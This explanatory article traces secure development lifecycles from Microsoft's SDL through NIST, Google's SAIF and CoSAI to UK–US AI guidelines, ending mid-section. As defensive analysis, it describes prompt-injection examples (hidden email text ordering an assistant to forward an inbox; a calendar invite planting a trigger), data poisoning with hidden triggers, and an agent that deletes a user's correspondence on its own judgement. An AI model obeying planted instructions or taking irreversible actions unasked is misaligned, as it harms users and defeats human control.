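# Secure development lifecycle frameworks for AI systems

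## What a secure development lifecycle is and what a trained model changes

A secure development lifecycle (SDL) is a process that assigns security tasks to every stage of making software, from design to the repair of flaws after release. It aims to find and remove vulnerabilities early, when they take less work to fix. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit to make a system break its security requirements. The best-known version of an SDL is Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, which the company made mandatory for most of its products in 2004.

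Since 2023, Google, a group of national cyber agencies, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and, in 2026, Microsoft itself have extended this kind of process to machine learning. Their versions keep its stages and vocabulary and have inherited some of its reputation. Whether they deserve that reputation depends on why the process worked for ordinary software and how far those reasons apply to a trained model.

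### From a security push to a standing process

Michael Howard, a Microsoft security engineer, recalls in the company's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that he gave Bill Gates a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, a book he had co-written. Gates emailed him the following Monday to say he had read it and loved it. A few days later Craig Mundie, another senior figure at Microsoft, suggested that the company concentrate on security, privacy, reliability and business practices. These became the four pillars of "Trustworthy Computing", the subject of a memo that Gates sent to all staff in January 2002.

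In CODE Magazine's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, Lipner, who helped run the effort, recalls that about four people trained all 8,500 Windows contributors in the last week of January. From 1 February, the contributors stopped their normal work to focus on security, starting with written models of how someone might attack each part of the system. A database recorded which developer had signed off on each file.

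Microsoft called this a "security push". Its timing was partly accidental, since Windows Server 2003 was already close to complete when management decided to act, according to Lipner and Howard (2005) in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*. They came to think a late push was good practice anyway, because it makes a team look at old code that nobody has touched for the new version. But the push had squeezed work that belonged across the whole of development into a few weeks, and it disrupted plans and schedules throughout the company, so Microsoft began spreading the work out. Early versions of the lifecycle existed by late 2003, and senior leadership approved a mandatory one in 2004, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software*. Lipner says in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* that it launched that July.

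The mandate covered any software that handles personal or sensitive information, runs in an organisation or connects to a network. Lipner and Howard give the *Magic School Bus* games for young children as an example of software it excluded.

### The stages

Training comes before any code is written, and every engineer in a covered group takes a security course each year. Lipner and Howard explain that the course is needed because, although a few new graduates have studied cryptography, hardly any have come across buffer overruns. A buffer overrun happens when a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, overwriting whatever is next to it. An attacker who controls the excess data can often use it to take over the program.

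At the requirements stage, the product team asks Microsoft's central security team for an adviser, called a "security buddy", who stays with the product until release. Together they set the security objectives and the conditions the product must meet to leave each stage.

Threat modelling happens during design. For each component, the team lists the assets the software has to protect and the interfaces through which someone could reach them. It then works out what could harm each asset, estimates how likely that is, and chooses a countermeasure. The team also measures the attack surface, which is the code that untrusted users can reach, and tries to shrink it. Lipner and Howard tell designers to assume that flaws will remain, so the software should run with the fewest privileges it needs and ship with rarely used features switched off. Microsoft's security team judged threat modelling the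 most valuable part of the lifecycle. Lipner and Howard acknowledge that this was an opinion, and bug counts could hardly confirm it, since much of the benefit comes from preventing bugs from being written.

During implementation, developers follow coding standards and run static analysis tools, which scan source code for known error patterns without running it. They also use fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed input to see what breaks. People also review the code, because the tools miss some errors. A security push is now scheduled during beta testing.

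The central security team carries out a Final Security Review two to six months before the product is finished. The reviewers interview the product team, re-examine bugs that the team had dismissed as harmless to security, and, for major releases, try to break in. Lipner and Howard are firm that this penetration testing is not a way to make software secure. If it turns up many bugs, the earlier stages have failed, and the team should redo them instead of just patching the bugs the testers found.

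The final stage, response, begins once customers have the product. Microsoft evaluates vulnerability reports, issues updates, and holds a post-mortem on each reported vulnerability.

### How one flaw becomes a rule

People credit the SDL with working mainly because of its post-mortems. Engineers trace a flaw to its cause, then ban the cause or update a tool to detect it, and over time flaws of that kind become less common.

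The standard example is strcpy, a C function that caused a great many buffer overruns because it copies text from one place in memory to another without checking whether it fits. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Bans Memcopy()* (2009) quoted Microsoft's rule from a book by Howard and David LeBlanc: when a function call turns up in three or more security bugs, the company bans it for new code. Howard's *Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) Banned Function Calls* (2011) gives the full list, with a replacement for nearly every entry, and sets a target that anyone can check, zero banned calls in new code and a falling number in old code. Howard says, in a passage that appears in Microsoft's *How did THAT security vulnerability slip through?*, that Microsoft changed well over 140,000 calls while building Windows Vista. Speers's *Helping Embedded Developers Code More Securely*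 (2019) reports, from a 2007 Microsoft presentation, that these bans eliminated 41 percent of the bugs removed early from Vista.

In 2007 attackers found a flaw that Microsoft's SDL had missed. A malformed animated cursor file could compromise Windows, including the newly released Vista. Computerworld's *Microsoft explains how the ANI bug got baked into Vista* covers Howard's post-mortem. The faulty code dated from Windows 2000, before the SDL, and used memcpy, a copying function that was not on the banned list. Microsoft's static analysis tools gave it only a very low-priority warning, because flagging every use of memcpy would produce too many false alarms, a problem that Howard said nobody had solved. Testers had fuzzed the cursor code extensively, but none of their test files contained the second header record that triggered the bug. Two further defences also failed. The compiler's overflow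 check did not apply to the faulty function. Vista randomised memory addresses so that attackers would have to guess them, but the surrounding code handled the error from a wrong guess instead of letting the program crash, so an attacker could try again.

Microsoft responded to each of these findings. It changed its fuzzing tools to duplicate elements in test files and began to reconsider when the compiler should apply its check. Two years later, Microsoft (2009) announced that it would move memcpy from its recommended bans to its required ones.

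Banning unsafe functions has limits. Howard warns that programmers can misuse the safer replacements, most often by giving the wrong buffer size. One of the two sample conversions in his own paper reverses the error test, so the function quits when the copy succeeds and continues when it fails. Many flaws also involve no unsafe function call. Howard's *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building More Secure Software* describes a 2007 flaw in Microsoft's DNS software, which translates internet names into addresses. The code had a buffer overrun, but the worse mistake was that anonymous outsiders could reach code meant only for administrators. Threat modelling is supposed to find that sort of error, which a list of banned functions cannot catch.

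### What the counts show

Microsoft published its first before-and-after numbers in 2005, comparing the security bulletins it issued in the first year of Windows 2000 with those for Windows Server 2003, the first version of Windows to go through most of the SDL. Naraine (2005) reported the totals in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*. In January 2008 Jeff Jones, a security strategy director at Microsoft, did the same for Vista and its predecessor XP, which ITBusiness.ca and Computerworld covered. He then published a comparison for calendar year 2007, described in Computerworld's *Microsoft ballyhoos Vista's lower patch count*. The only count by an outsider, *Which database is more secure?* (Litchfield, 2006), covers SQL Server, Microsoft's database. Litchfield is a security researcher who had found many of the flaws he counted.

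| Comparison | Before | After | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003, bulletins in first year | 62 | 24 | Microsoft, in Naraine |
| Windows XP and Vista, known flaws in first year, fixed and unfixed | 119 to 129 | 66 | Jones, in ITBusiness.ca and Computerworld |
| Windows XP Service Pack 2 and Vista, critical or important flaws fixed in 2007 | 50 | 36 | Jones, in Computerworld |
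| SQL Server, 2002 and January 2003 to November 2006, flaws that outsiders reported | 42 | 3 | Litchfield (totals added up from his list) |

All the numbers point the same way, but their sizes are somewhat doubtful. ITBusiness.ca reports 65 fixed flaws in XP, Wilson's *Windows Vista Security One Year Later* reports 68, and Computerworld gives a total that matches neither. It is also unclear what counts as one vulnerability. In Infopackets' *Once Again Microsoft Says Windows Vista 'Most Secure'*, Eric Schultze of the patching company Shavlik asked whether a single patch that fixes five issues counts as one vulnerability or five.

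The choice of baseline matters more. Vista had roughly half as many flaws as the original XP of 2001. But Jones found only 20 percent fewer than in XP with its second service pack over the same twelve months, according to Softpedia's *Microsoft Still Shooting at XP SP2 with the Vista Gun*. Howard (2008), in *Building Security into Windows Vista and the Microsoft Culture*, wrote that Vista was on track for about 50 percent fewer than XP with that service pack, and credited the SDL. The two claims are hard to reconcile. Even the 20 percent figure is hard to interpret, because Microsoft had also put a lot of security work into the service pack.

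A count of known flaws also depends on how many people are looking for them. A critic in SC Magazine said he knew of no businesses or federal bodies running Vista yet, so malware writers had little reason to bother with it. Jones himself said his figures do not show which system is more secure. Howard defended vulnerability counts as the only concrete metric available, which is probably right, but that does not make them a good metric.

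Litchfield's numbers are the most persuasive of the set. He did not work for Microsoft, and he knew of good researchers who were trying to break SQL Server and failing. He listed 154 flaws in Oracle's rival database in 2005 and 2006 alone, and judged that Oracle had nothing like an SDL. He credited the SDL with Microsoft's improvement because it fed the lessons from each mistake into the next round of work. However, one thorough clean-up in 2002 would have produced much the same drop in SQL Server 2000's flaws as a permanent change of process. SQL Server 2005 is better evidence, because it was among the first products to go through the whole SDL, and a year after its launch nobody had announced a flaw in it.

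The SDL probably reduced flaws in Microsoft's software, but nobody can say with much precision by how much. There was no controlled comparison. Lipner and Howard called conclusive claims "premature" in 2005, and later flaw counts do not entirely settle the question.

### NIST's catalogue

Other companies and standards bodies wrote their own versions of the process, and NIST gathered the common parts into its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF). Version 1.1 came out in February 2022 as Special Publication 800-218. It differs from Microsoft's SDL in kind. Microsoft's lifecycle is one company's procedure, with an order and a team that can hold up a release. The SSDF is a catalogue of nineteen practices, which NIST breaks into smaller tasks with examples and pointers to existing standards, and it leaves each developer to decide when and how to carry them out. NIST sorts the practices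 into four groups:

- Prepare the Organization: set security requirements, assign roles and train people, choose tools, agree on how to check the software, and secure the computers on which developers build it.
- Protect Software: keep code safe from theft and tampering, give customers a way to verify that a release is genuine, and archive every release.
- Produce Well-Secured Software: design against known threats and review the design, reuse components that are already well secured, follow secure coding rules, configure the build tools, review the code, test the running program, and ship it with safe default settings.
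- Respond to Vulnerabilities: keep looking for vulnerabilities after release, rank and fix them, and analyse their root causes.

The last group of NIST's practices includes Microsoft's feedback loop almost unchanged. NIST asks developers to look for patterns in root causes over time, search the rest of the software for the same flaw to remove the whole class, and change their process to keep it from returning. Version 1.1 covers software in general, and NIST addressed AI models later in a separate profile.

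### What changes when the product is a trained model

An engineer who wants a program to reject bad passwords writes code to do so, and a colleague can read that code. A language model instead acquires its behaviour through training. Engineers write a training program that shows the model enormous numbers of examples and, after each batch, slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to bring its output closer to the desired one. A large model has billions of weights. The code that runs the finished model is short and fairly ordinary. What the model does with a given request depends almost entirely on the weights, and therefore on the data that shaped them.

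This breaks Microsoft's feedback loop at the first step, because when a model gives someone dangerous instructions, no engineer can open the weights and find the faulty number. Researchers can link some of the activity inside a network to recognisable concepts, but they can't review a network as they would a source file. Fixing the problem is also hard. Developers can train the model further on examples of the right behaviour or put a filter around it, and either may help a good deal, but neither rules out the failure the way a ban on strcpy rules out calls to that function. Further training makes the bad behaviour less likely on inputs that resemble the new examples, but it guarantees nothing about other inputs and can change behaviour that developers meant to leave alone. Developers also can't count the remaining failures down to zero, as they can with banned calls, because nobody can list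 the inputs that will trigger the problem.

In a data poisoning attack, someone tampers with training data to change what the trained model does. This has only a loose parallel in ordinary software, because a reviewer might spot a malicious line added to source code, but a human reader has little chance of finding a few hundred poisoned documents among billions.

The other large difference is that a language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives a single stream of text, which can hold the developer's instructions, the user's question and the contents of any web page or email it has to process. Prompt injection is text that reaches the model as data but that the model follows as an instruction. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which an attacker typed a command into a form field and the database ran it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command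 and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. For language models, developers mark which parts of the text come from whom and train the model to give priority to the right ones, but this is a learned habit that an ingenious attacker can sometimes get around.

Securing an AI system therefore depends heavily on testing the finished product, often by red teaming, which means trying to make the system fail as an adversary would. Red teaming is closely related to penetration testing, which Lipner and Howard said should only confirm that the earlier stages had worked. But for a model, much of what those stages relied on is missing.

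Another gap is that Microsoft designed the SDL to defend against attackers, but a model can do serious damage even when no one attacks it. This gap goes back to Trustworthy Computing, where Microsoft listed security and reliability as separate pillars and the SDL was for security.

When a company sells an AI assistant that reads and manages customers' email, four quite different things can go wrong, so it helps to be exact about what a framework covers.

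A faulty access check might let one customer see another's messages. This is a failure in the *surrounding software*, meaning the code, infrastructure, access controls and interfaces around the model. An intruder might copy the weights or alter the training data, which is a failure to protect the *model artefacts*, a term that also covers configuration and reward models (models that score another model's answers during training). An outsider might send an email with hidden text telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the assistant might do it. This concerns *behaviour under attack*, what a model does when someone is trying to subvert it. Or a customer might ask the assistant to tidy the inbox, and it might permanently delete three years of correspondence that it judged unimportant. This concerns *behaviour without an attacker*.

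The same incident can involve more than one of these. If someone poisons the training data so that the assistant leaks messages whenever it meets a certain phrase, they have tampered with an artefact, but the harm appears in the assistant's behaviour. Practices are therefore sorted by what they act on. Controls over who may edit the training data protect artefacts, while tests that search for the hidden phrase in the finished model address behaviour under attack, though neither would have saved the three years of correspondence.

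## Google's Secure AI Framework

In June 2023 Google published its Secure AI Framework (SAIF). It is much looser than Microsoft's lifecycle or NIST's catalogue. Google gives six elements, each a broad instruction to any organisation that builds or uses AI:

1. Expand strong security foundations to AI. Apply the protections the organisation already has, build up staff expertise in AI, and adapt old defences to new attacks, as with prompt injection, where Google suggests borrowing from defences against SQL injection.
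2. Extend detection and response. Watch what goes into and comes out of generative models for anomalies, and use intelligence about attackers to anticipate what they will try.
3. Automate defences. Use AI to respond to incidents faster, because attackers will probably use it to scale up their own work.
4. Harmonise controls across platforms. Give every AI application the same protections, and build them into the software development lifecycle.
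5. Adapt controls through faster feedback. Test continuously, feed incidents and user reports back into the model's training, and run red team exercises.
6. Put AI risks in the context of the business. Assess each deployment from end to end, including where its data came from and how the system behaves in operation, and build automated checks on its performance.

The fifth element is the closest Google comes to Microsoft's post-mortems, though it mostly suggests more training where Microsoft could ban a function.

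SAIF's six elements have no set order, and Google attaches no release gate to them. *SAIF in the real world*, by Chuvakin and Stone of Google Cloud, orders them by mapping them to six stages of a model's life, from choosing a problem to monitoring the deployed model. It calls SAIF an "umbrella" onto which other frameworks map. Its best illustration of the sixth element compares three invented chatbots: an internal one that answers new employees' questions, one open to anyone on the internet, and a customer service one that can cancel orders. All three are vulnerable to prompt injection, but the risk is higher for the public chatbot than for the internal one, and highest for the one that can take actions.

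### The Risk Map

Google later added the Risk Map, which is far more specific. Google's *SAIF Map* divides an AI system into four components. Data covers the sources of training data and the steps that filter and process it. Infrastructure covers the code, storage and servers on which the model depends. The model component is the model itself, with the handling of its inputs and outputs. The application is the product people use, along with any agents or plugins attached to it. (An agent is a system in which a model can take actions, such as sending an email, as well as produce text.)

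The map also splits organisations by role into model creators, which train or fine-tune models, and model consumers, which build products on them. A company can be both, as Google is. Google's *Risks* describes 15 risks and names the role that can mitigate each, while *Controls* lists 24 controls and names who can implement them. Sixteen of the controls address particular risks. The other eight, which include red teaming, incident response and staff policies, apply to nearly all the risks.

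For each risk, Google's *SAIF Risk Map* marks where it enters the system, where someone could notice it, and where an organisation can act. Poisoned data, for example, can enter before the developer handles it, when an attacker plants text on a public website that a crawler later collects. It can also come from an insider who edits a stored dataset or adds bad examples to the fine-tuning data. Someone might notice the problem while filtering the data or evaluating the model. Otherwise it appears in the finished model, perhaps only when something triggers it.

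Google lists five controls against it, all of which fall to the model creator:

- remove poisoned examples from the data;
- keep an inventory of data and models;
- restrict who can reach them;
- verify that nobody has altered them;
- use development tools with secure default settings.

Four of these mainly protect data the developer already holds, so they work well against the insider. They do little against the attacker with the website, who never needs access to the developer's systems. Defending against that attacker depends almost entirely on removing the poisoned examples, and *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, a Google paper by Grzelak, Olive and Pande, acknowledges that changes to datasets are harder to check than changes to code. *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, by Curry and Beanish, recommends automated checks for statistical anomalies,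 but a small number of planted documents might not shift the statistics at all.

Google's Adversarial Training and Testing control could include searching the finished model for hidden triggers. However, Google does not list it as a control against data poisoning, so that search is left to red teaming.

### Sorting the 15 risks

The table sorts the risks into the four kinds of coverage according to what goes wrong. The controls against a risk can be of a different kind from the risk.

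| Risk | What goes wrong | Who can mitigate it, according to Google | Kind of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Poisoning | Someone alters training data to change the model | Creators | Model artefacts |
| Unauthorized Training Data | A developer trains on data it has no right to use | Creators | Model artefacts |
| Model Source Tampering | Someone tampers with the model's code, dependencies or weights | Creators | Model artefacts |
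| Model Exfiltration | Someone steals the model | Both | Model artefacts |
| Excessive Data Handling | An organisation keeps or shares more user data than its policies allow | Creators | Surrounding software |
| Model Deployment Tampering | Someone alters the systems that deploy and run the model | Both | Surrounding software |
| Denial of ML Service | Too many queries, or very costly ones, take the service down | Consumers | Surrounding software |
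| Model Reverse Engineering | Someone clones the model by collecting its answers | Consumers | Surrounding software |
| Insecure Integrated Component | A flaw in a plugin, library or application lets an attacker in | Consumers | Surrounding software |
| Prompt Injection | The model follows instructions planted in its input | Both | Behaviour under attack |
| Model Evasion | Small changes to an input make the model misread it | Both | Behaviour under attack |
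| Sensitive Data Disclosure | The model reveals private data | Both | Behaviour, with or without an attacker |
| Insecure Model Output | An application passes on harmful output without checking it | Consumers | Behaviour, with or without an attacker |
| Rogue Actions | An agent does something nobody intended | Consumers | Behaviour, with or without an attacker |
| Inferred Sensitive Data | The model works out private facts about someone | Both | Behaviour without an attacker |

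Some of these placements are debatable. Model Evasion is mostly about attackers, such as people who put stickers on a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car, but Google notes that ordinary wear on the sign can have the same effect. Insecure Model Output is partly a fault in the application, which should have checked the text. In Google's example, a company asks a model for a promotional email and gets one with a link to malware, which can happen without an attack.

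Nine of the 15 risks concern the software around the model or the artefacts that go into it. Google chose this emphasis deliberately, contrasting SAIF with approaches that look mainly at the model, which could miss serious problems such as a stolen model or a compromised server. But only four risks cover what a model does when nobody is attacking it, and two of those are about private information. Even the privacy coverage is partial, because Google says a model's correct inference of something private about a person can count as a privacy incident, but treats a wrong inference as a factuality issue.

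### Rogue Actions

Rogue Actions is the one risk that covers harmful acts by an agent. Google defines it as "Unintended actions executed by a model-based agent via extensions, whether accidental or malicious." Google attributes accidental rogue actions to mistakes in planning, reasoning or sensing the environment. Small variations in the input can also change what an agent does, even when nobody planted them. Google's *Focus on Agents* says that accidental rogue actions are "sometimes known as misalignment" and gives the example of an agent that shares private information by emailing the wrong Mike.

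Google lists three controls against Rogue Actions on its page of risks, and its page of controls adds a fourth:

- Agent Permissions: give the agent only the tools and actions it needs, and adjust them to the task.
- Agent User Control: get the user's approval for any action that alters user data or acts on the user's behalf.
- Output Validation and Sanitization: block or clean insecure output before it reaches other software.
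- Agent Observability, the newer addition: log the agent's actions, tool use and reasoning so that people can audit them.

The assistant that deleted three years of a customer's correspondence is a fair test of these controls. Limiting permissions helps if the developer can do without a delete tool, for example by letting the assistant archive messages but not erase them. Output validation probably doesn't help, because a command to delete an email looks the same whether or not the email should be deleted. The customer can learn what happened from the logs, which is useful mainly if there is a backup.

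User approval is the control most likely to have saved the correspondence. But Google's wording, taken literally, requires the customer to approve every deletion in a mailbox of thousands, and people who must click "yes" hundreds of times soon stop reading the prompts. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) sets a more workable standard, calling for explicit confirmation of critical or irreversible actions, such as deleting large amounts of data. A single prompt giving the number of messages and the years they covered would probably have been enough.

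All four controls act on the software around the model. They limit the harm a bad decision can cause, but do not make the model less likely to treat old correspondence as unimportant. Adversarial Training and Testing acts on the model, but Google does not map it to Rogue Actions, and its purpose is to make models robust to adversarial inputs. Red teaming applies to every risk, but Google also defines it as adversarial attacks.

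Google also assigns Rogue Actions to model consumers alone. There is a reasonable case for this, since the company that builds the email assistant chooses its tools, knows which actions its customers can't undo, and can put a confirmation prompt in the right place. Google holds that the severity of a rogue action is proportional to what the agent can do, which the consumer controls. But mistakes in planning and reasoning come at least partly from the model, and the consumer usually can't retrain a model that another company made. Google assigns that company no part in dealing with these mistakes, although it is best placed to make them rarer.

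Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a questionnaire for security staff, narrows this gap a little. One of its seven questions is whether the agent runs on a model with built-in safeguards, which Google says can prevent "many forms of unwanted actions by default". However, the question is about safeguards against prompt injection and harmful content. Another question covers testing, but only for prompt injection. A company could truthfully answer "yes" to all seven without ever having tested what its agent breaks while doing ordinary tasks.

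This is partly because Google never meant SAIF to cover everything. *Why SAIF?* calls the framework one part of Google's approach to responsible AI and points to the company's other practices for safety, fairness and interpretability. That division is sensible in general, but it fits poorly with a risk that Google put in SAIF and defines as including accidents.

### Human control, limited powers and observability

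Agents became a much larger part of SAIF in 2025. That May, Díaz, Kern and Olive set out three principles, each of which corresponds to one of the agent controls above.

Human control means that every agent has a known person or group in charge of it. The system must distinguish their instructions from everything else the agent reads, and must get approval before doing anything critical or irreversible. When several people share an agent, it must also identify who is giving an instruction and what that person may do.

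The principle of limited powers builds on least privilege, which was also a design requirement in Microsoft's lifecycle. Díaz and colleagues want an agent's permissions to change with the user's current request, so that an agent helping with creative writing can't delete files, even if it may delete them during another task. An agent must also not be able to widen its own permissions.

Observability means logging an agent's inputs, the tools it used, what it passed to them, the outputs and, ideally, its intermediate reasoning. Developers also need to label each available action, for instance as read-only or data-changing, so that automatic checks and human reviewers can identify what kind of action it is.

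The principles address risks that come from how agents work. An agent typically plans in a loop, taking a step, looking at the result and revising the plan. Each pass is another chance to make a mistake or pick up a hostile instruction. Agents may also have memory, so an instruction hidden in one document can influence a later, unrelated task. In Google's example, a calendar invitation contains a hidden rule to open the user's front door whenever the user says a certain unrelated word.

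To enforce the principles, Google combines two layers of defence. The first consists of what Díaz and colleagues call policy engines, ordinary software outside the model. When the agent tries to use a tool, the policy engine intercepts the request, checks it against fixed rules, and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. In their example, the engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. A rule can also depend on the agent's earlier actions, for instance by stopping it from emailing outsiders just after it has processed data from a suspicious source.

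The rule applies regardless of the model's reasoning, and engineers can test it like any other code. But rules take little account of context. Reading a document and then sending an email may be what the user asked for, or it may be theft, and a simple rule can't distinguish the two. Writing good rules for thousands of possible actions is also a lot of work.

The second layer relies on models' judgement. Developers train the main model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them, and add smaller guard models that scan inputs and outputs for signs of an attack. They can also have a model estimate how likely the agent's plan is to end badly. These defences handle unfamiliar situations better, but new attacks can still get past them, and Díaz and colleagues say they are inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions.

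Díaz and colleagues present the two layers mainly as a defence against prompt injection, but the layers differ a lot in how well they handle accidents. A spending limit works just as well when the agent has misread a web page as when an attacker has hijacked the agent. Training on attacks and scanning for them don't help with a misread page, because there is no attack to recognise. In the second layer, only the check on the agent's plan could catch an honest mistake, and they describe that check in only two sentences.

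### What Google discloses about its own use

Google describes SAIF as an "externalization" of the internal framework it uses to secure its own AI. It is hard for outsiders to tell how closely the two match. Curry and Beanish come closest to showing this, because for each control they separate what Google does from what its cloud customers should consider doing. Google says it filters harmful and sensitive material from the training data for its Gemini models, and that it doesn't train its foundation models on cloud customers' data without permission. It also trained its VaultGemma model from scratch with differential privacy, a technique that adds calibrated noise to limit what a model can reveal about any one person in its data.

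Some of the other entries are less informative. Under the inventory control, for example, Curry and Beanish explain that customers can see all their Google Cloud resources in a console, a product feature that reveals little about how Google tracks its own models. They also give no figures for how much poisoned data the Gemini filters catch.

According to Grzelak, Olive and Pande, Google continuously scans its infrastructure, including the systems that hold AI training data, for known vulnerabilities. A separate group looks for attacks in progress, another studies attackers, and red teams attack Google's own systems. The groups use one another's findings. When the threat researchers learn of a new attack technique, the red team builds a test for it, which the vulnerability team can then automate.

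Grzelak and colleagues also acknowledge that testing has limits. The same prompt can produce different answers at different times, so a few good results give less assurance than they would for ordinary code. One remedy they suggest is to have a second model judge the first one's answers, but they note that an attacker may be able to get hostile text through the first model to the judge.

None of these papers describes an outside audit of whether Google follows its own framework. The closest equivalent is the company's bug bounty, through which outside researchers report weaknesses, alongside the work of Google's own red teams and reviewers. These test the products, but they don't show whether Google applies all 24 controls or whether the controls made a product safer. There seems to be no equivalent for SAIF of Litchfield's flaw count for SQL Server. Other organisations use Google's vocabulary.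 For example, FINOS, a finance-industry open-source foundation, refers to Rogue Actions in its catalogue of threats to generative AI. This is a sign of adoption, but it doesn't show that the controls work.

### The transfer to CoSAI

Google announced the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) with other companies in July 2024. In *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*, Adkins and Venables (2024) presented it as a way to put SAIF into practice, which they said required close collaboration across the industry. CoSAI is a project of OASIS Open, a standards consortium. According to CoSAI's *Addressing What's Next in Securing Enterprise AI*, it has more than 45 partner organisations, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and IBM. Google donated the data behind the Risk Map to CoSAI on 16 September 2025 (CoSAI, *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF)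 Data to Coalition for Secure AI*, 2025). Google still has a strong influence on the coalition, since CoSAI lists a Google employee and a Cisco employee as co-chairs of its governing board.

CoSAI now publishes the map as structured files that other software can read. In October 2025 it replaced the single box for agents and plugins with separate components, including reasoning, tools and memory. It also expanded Google's two roles to seven, among them model providers, application developers and end users. By June 2026 CoSAI's control table referred to at least 20 risks beyond Google's 15, such as unregistered agents, credentials that leak from one customer's agent to another's, and poisoned databases from which models retrieve documents. Google's risks page gives output validation as the control for Insecure Model Output, but its controls page gives adversarial training instead. CoSAI resolved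 this inconsistency by listing both.

Most of the added risks concern the surrounding software or the model artefacts. An exception is the runaway loop, in which an agent keeps calling tools without stopping. This can happen without an attacker. CoSAI's control limits each agent's turns and budget and cuts the agent off when it exceeds either limit. This is useful, but it doesn't prevent harmful actions that stay within the limits, such as deleting a mailbox.

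For Rogue Actions, CoSAI kept Google's four controls. It assigns them to the companies that build, host or serve agents and applications, and end users share responsibility for approvals. The model provider isn't responsible for any of the four, so the division of labour is much the same as Google's.

The coalition has also published separate papers on signing models so that users can detect tampering, responding to AI incidents, agents' identities, the division of responsibilities, and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools (CoSAI, 2026). It is preparing a second version of the protocol guidance.

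Under its principle of limited powers, Google wants an agent's permissions to follow the user's current intent. CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Unveils New Agentic Identity and Security Research* (2026) names two unsolved problems, one of which is how to judge reliably what an agent is trying to accomplish. A fixed spending limit doesn't depend on solving that problem, but permissions that adapt to each request probably do, because something has to decide whether the agent's next step serves what the user asked for.

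## The 2023 joint government guidelines and the British code that followed

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* on 27 November 2023, five months after Google published SAIF. The NCSC is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Another 21 agencies and ministries co-published the guidelines, including the FBI, the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of France, Germany, Israel and Japan. The signatories came from 18 countries, according to NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*.

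The UK led the work on the guidelines. Claire W's NCSC blog post, *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, links the work to the AI Safety Summit that the UK had hosted earlier that month, where the talks on cyber security stressed AI that is "secure by design". This is much the same idea as Microsoft's lifecycle, and it makes the manufacturer responsible for most of the work.

Seventeen organisations contributed to the guidelines. The companies were Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Imbue, Inflection, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and Scale AI, and the rest were research bodies such as RAND and the Alan Turing Institute. Meta and Amazon are not on the list. NCSC and CISA don't record who contributed what.

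Several leading model developers therefore contributed to the guidelines, but NCSC and CISA wrote chiefly for providers that use a model hosted by an organisation or reach one through an API (an application programming interface, which lets one company's software send requests to another's). They define a provider as a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. The company selling the email assistant is typical of the providers they had in mind. It probably didn't train the model in its product, and it may send every customer's messages to the company that did.

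### Four stages and 17 guidelines

NCSC and CISA divide the guidelines into design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance, and align them closely with NIST's SSDF. Each guideline describes a provider that already follows it ("You release models, applications or systems only after..."). The guidelines have no release gates like Microsoft's, and words such as "appropriate" and "if necessary" leave a great deal to the provider's judgement.

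The four design guidelines concern staff awareness, threat modelling, system design and the choice of model. A provider should first be confident that the task needs AI. If it imports someone else's model, it should scan the file, run it in isolation and treat it as untrusted code, because a model file can contain code that runs when someone loads it. If it calls an outside API, it should control what data leaves the organisation, for instance by making users log in and confirm before they send anything sensitive. The most secure settings should be the default, and users should have to opt in to riskier capabilities. NCSC and CISA also suggest weighing the benefits of simpler models, whose outputs are easier to interpret, but this is of little use to a company building an email assistant, since any model good enough for the job is too complex to interpret in that way.

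For the development stage, the guidelines say providers should hold AI suppliers to the standards they apply to other software, and have a substitute ready for any critical system in case a supplier falls short. Providers should protect prompts, user feedback and logs as well as models and data, and be able to restore all of them to a known good state after a compromise. Their documentation should record the sources of the training data and the model's intended scope, guardrails and potential failure modes. The guidelines also cover technical debt, the extra work created later by shortcuts that save time now. NCSC and CISA expect it to be high in AI because development cycles are short and few protocols are settled.

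The five deployment guidelines cover infrastructure, the model, incidents, release and users. A provider has to guard the model's query interface as well as its files, since attackers can clone a model from its answers. It should also share cryptographic hashes of the weights as soon as training ends. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so customers can check that they have the genuine model. Customers should get good audit logs at no extra charge.

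Once the system is running, the provider should monitor its inputs and outputs, manage updates and share what it learns. NCSC and CISA recognise that a change to the data, the model or the prompts can change how the system behaves, so a provider might treat a major update as a new version and test it accordingly. The provider should also let outside researchers look for vulnerabilities, publish bulletins about any they find, and fix problems quickly. NCSC and CISA don't ask for post-mortems like Microsoft's.

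### The lines that touch behaviour

According to NCSC and CISA, providers who follow the guidelines will build AI systems that "function as intended", stay available and don't leak data. That aim seems to cover failures that involve no attacker, such as an assistant deleting three years of correspondence, but the guidelines mostly don't address them. Most protect the surrounding software or the model artefacts, and none is mainly about how a system behaves when no one is attacking it.

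Three passages come close to covering harm that involves no attacker. In threat modelling, a provider should work out the consequences for the system, its users, organisations and society if an AI component "is compromised or behaves unexpectedly". A component can behave unexpectedly without being attacked, so a company that took this phrase seriously would ask, before writing any code, what its assistant might do to a mailbox by mistake. But for help with threat modelling, NCSC and CISA refer readers to OWASP, a software security foundation, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics that adversaries use against machine learning, neither of which is an obvious place to learn about accidental failures.

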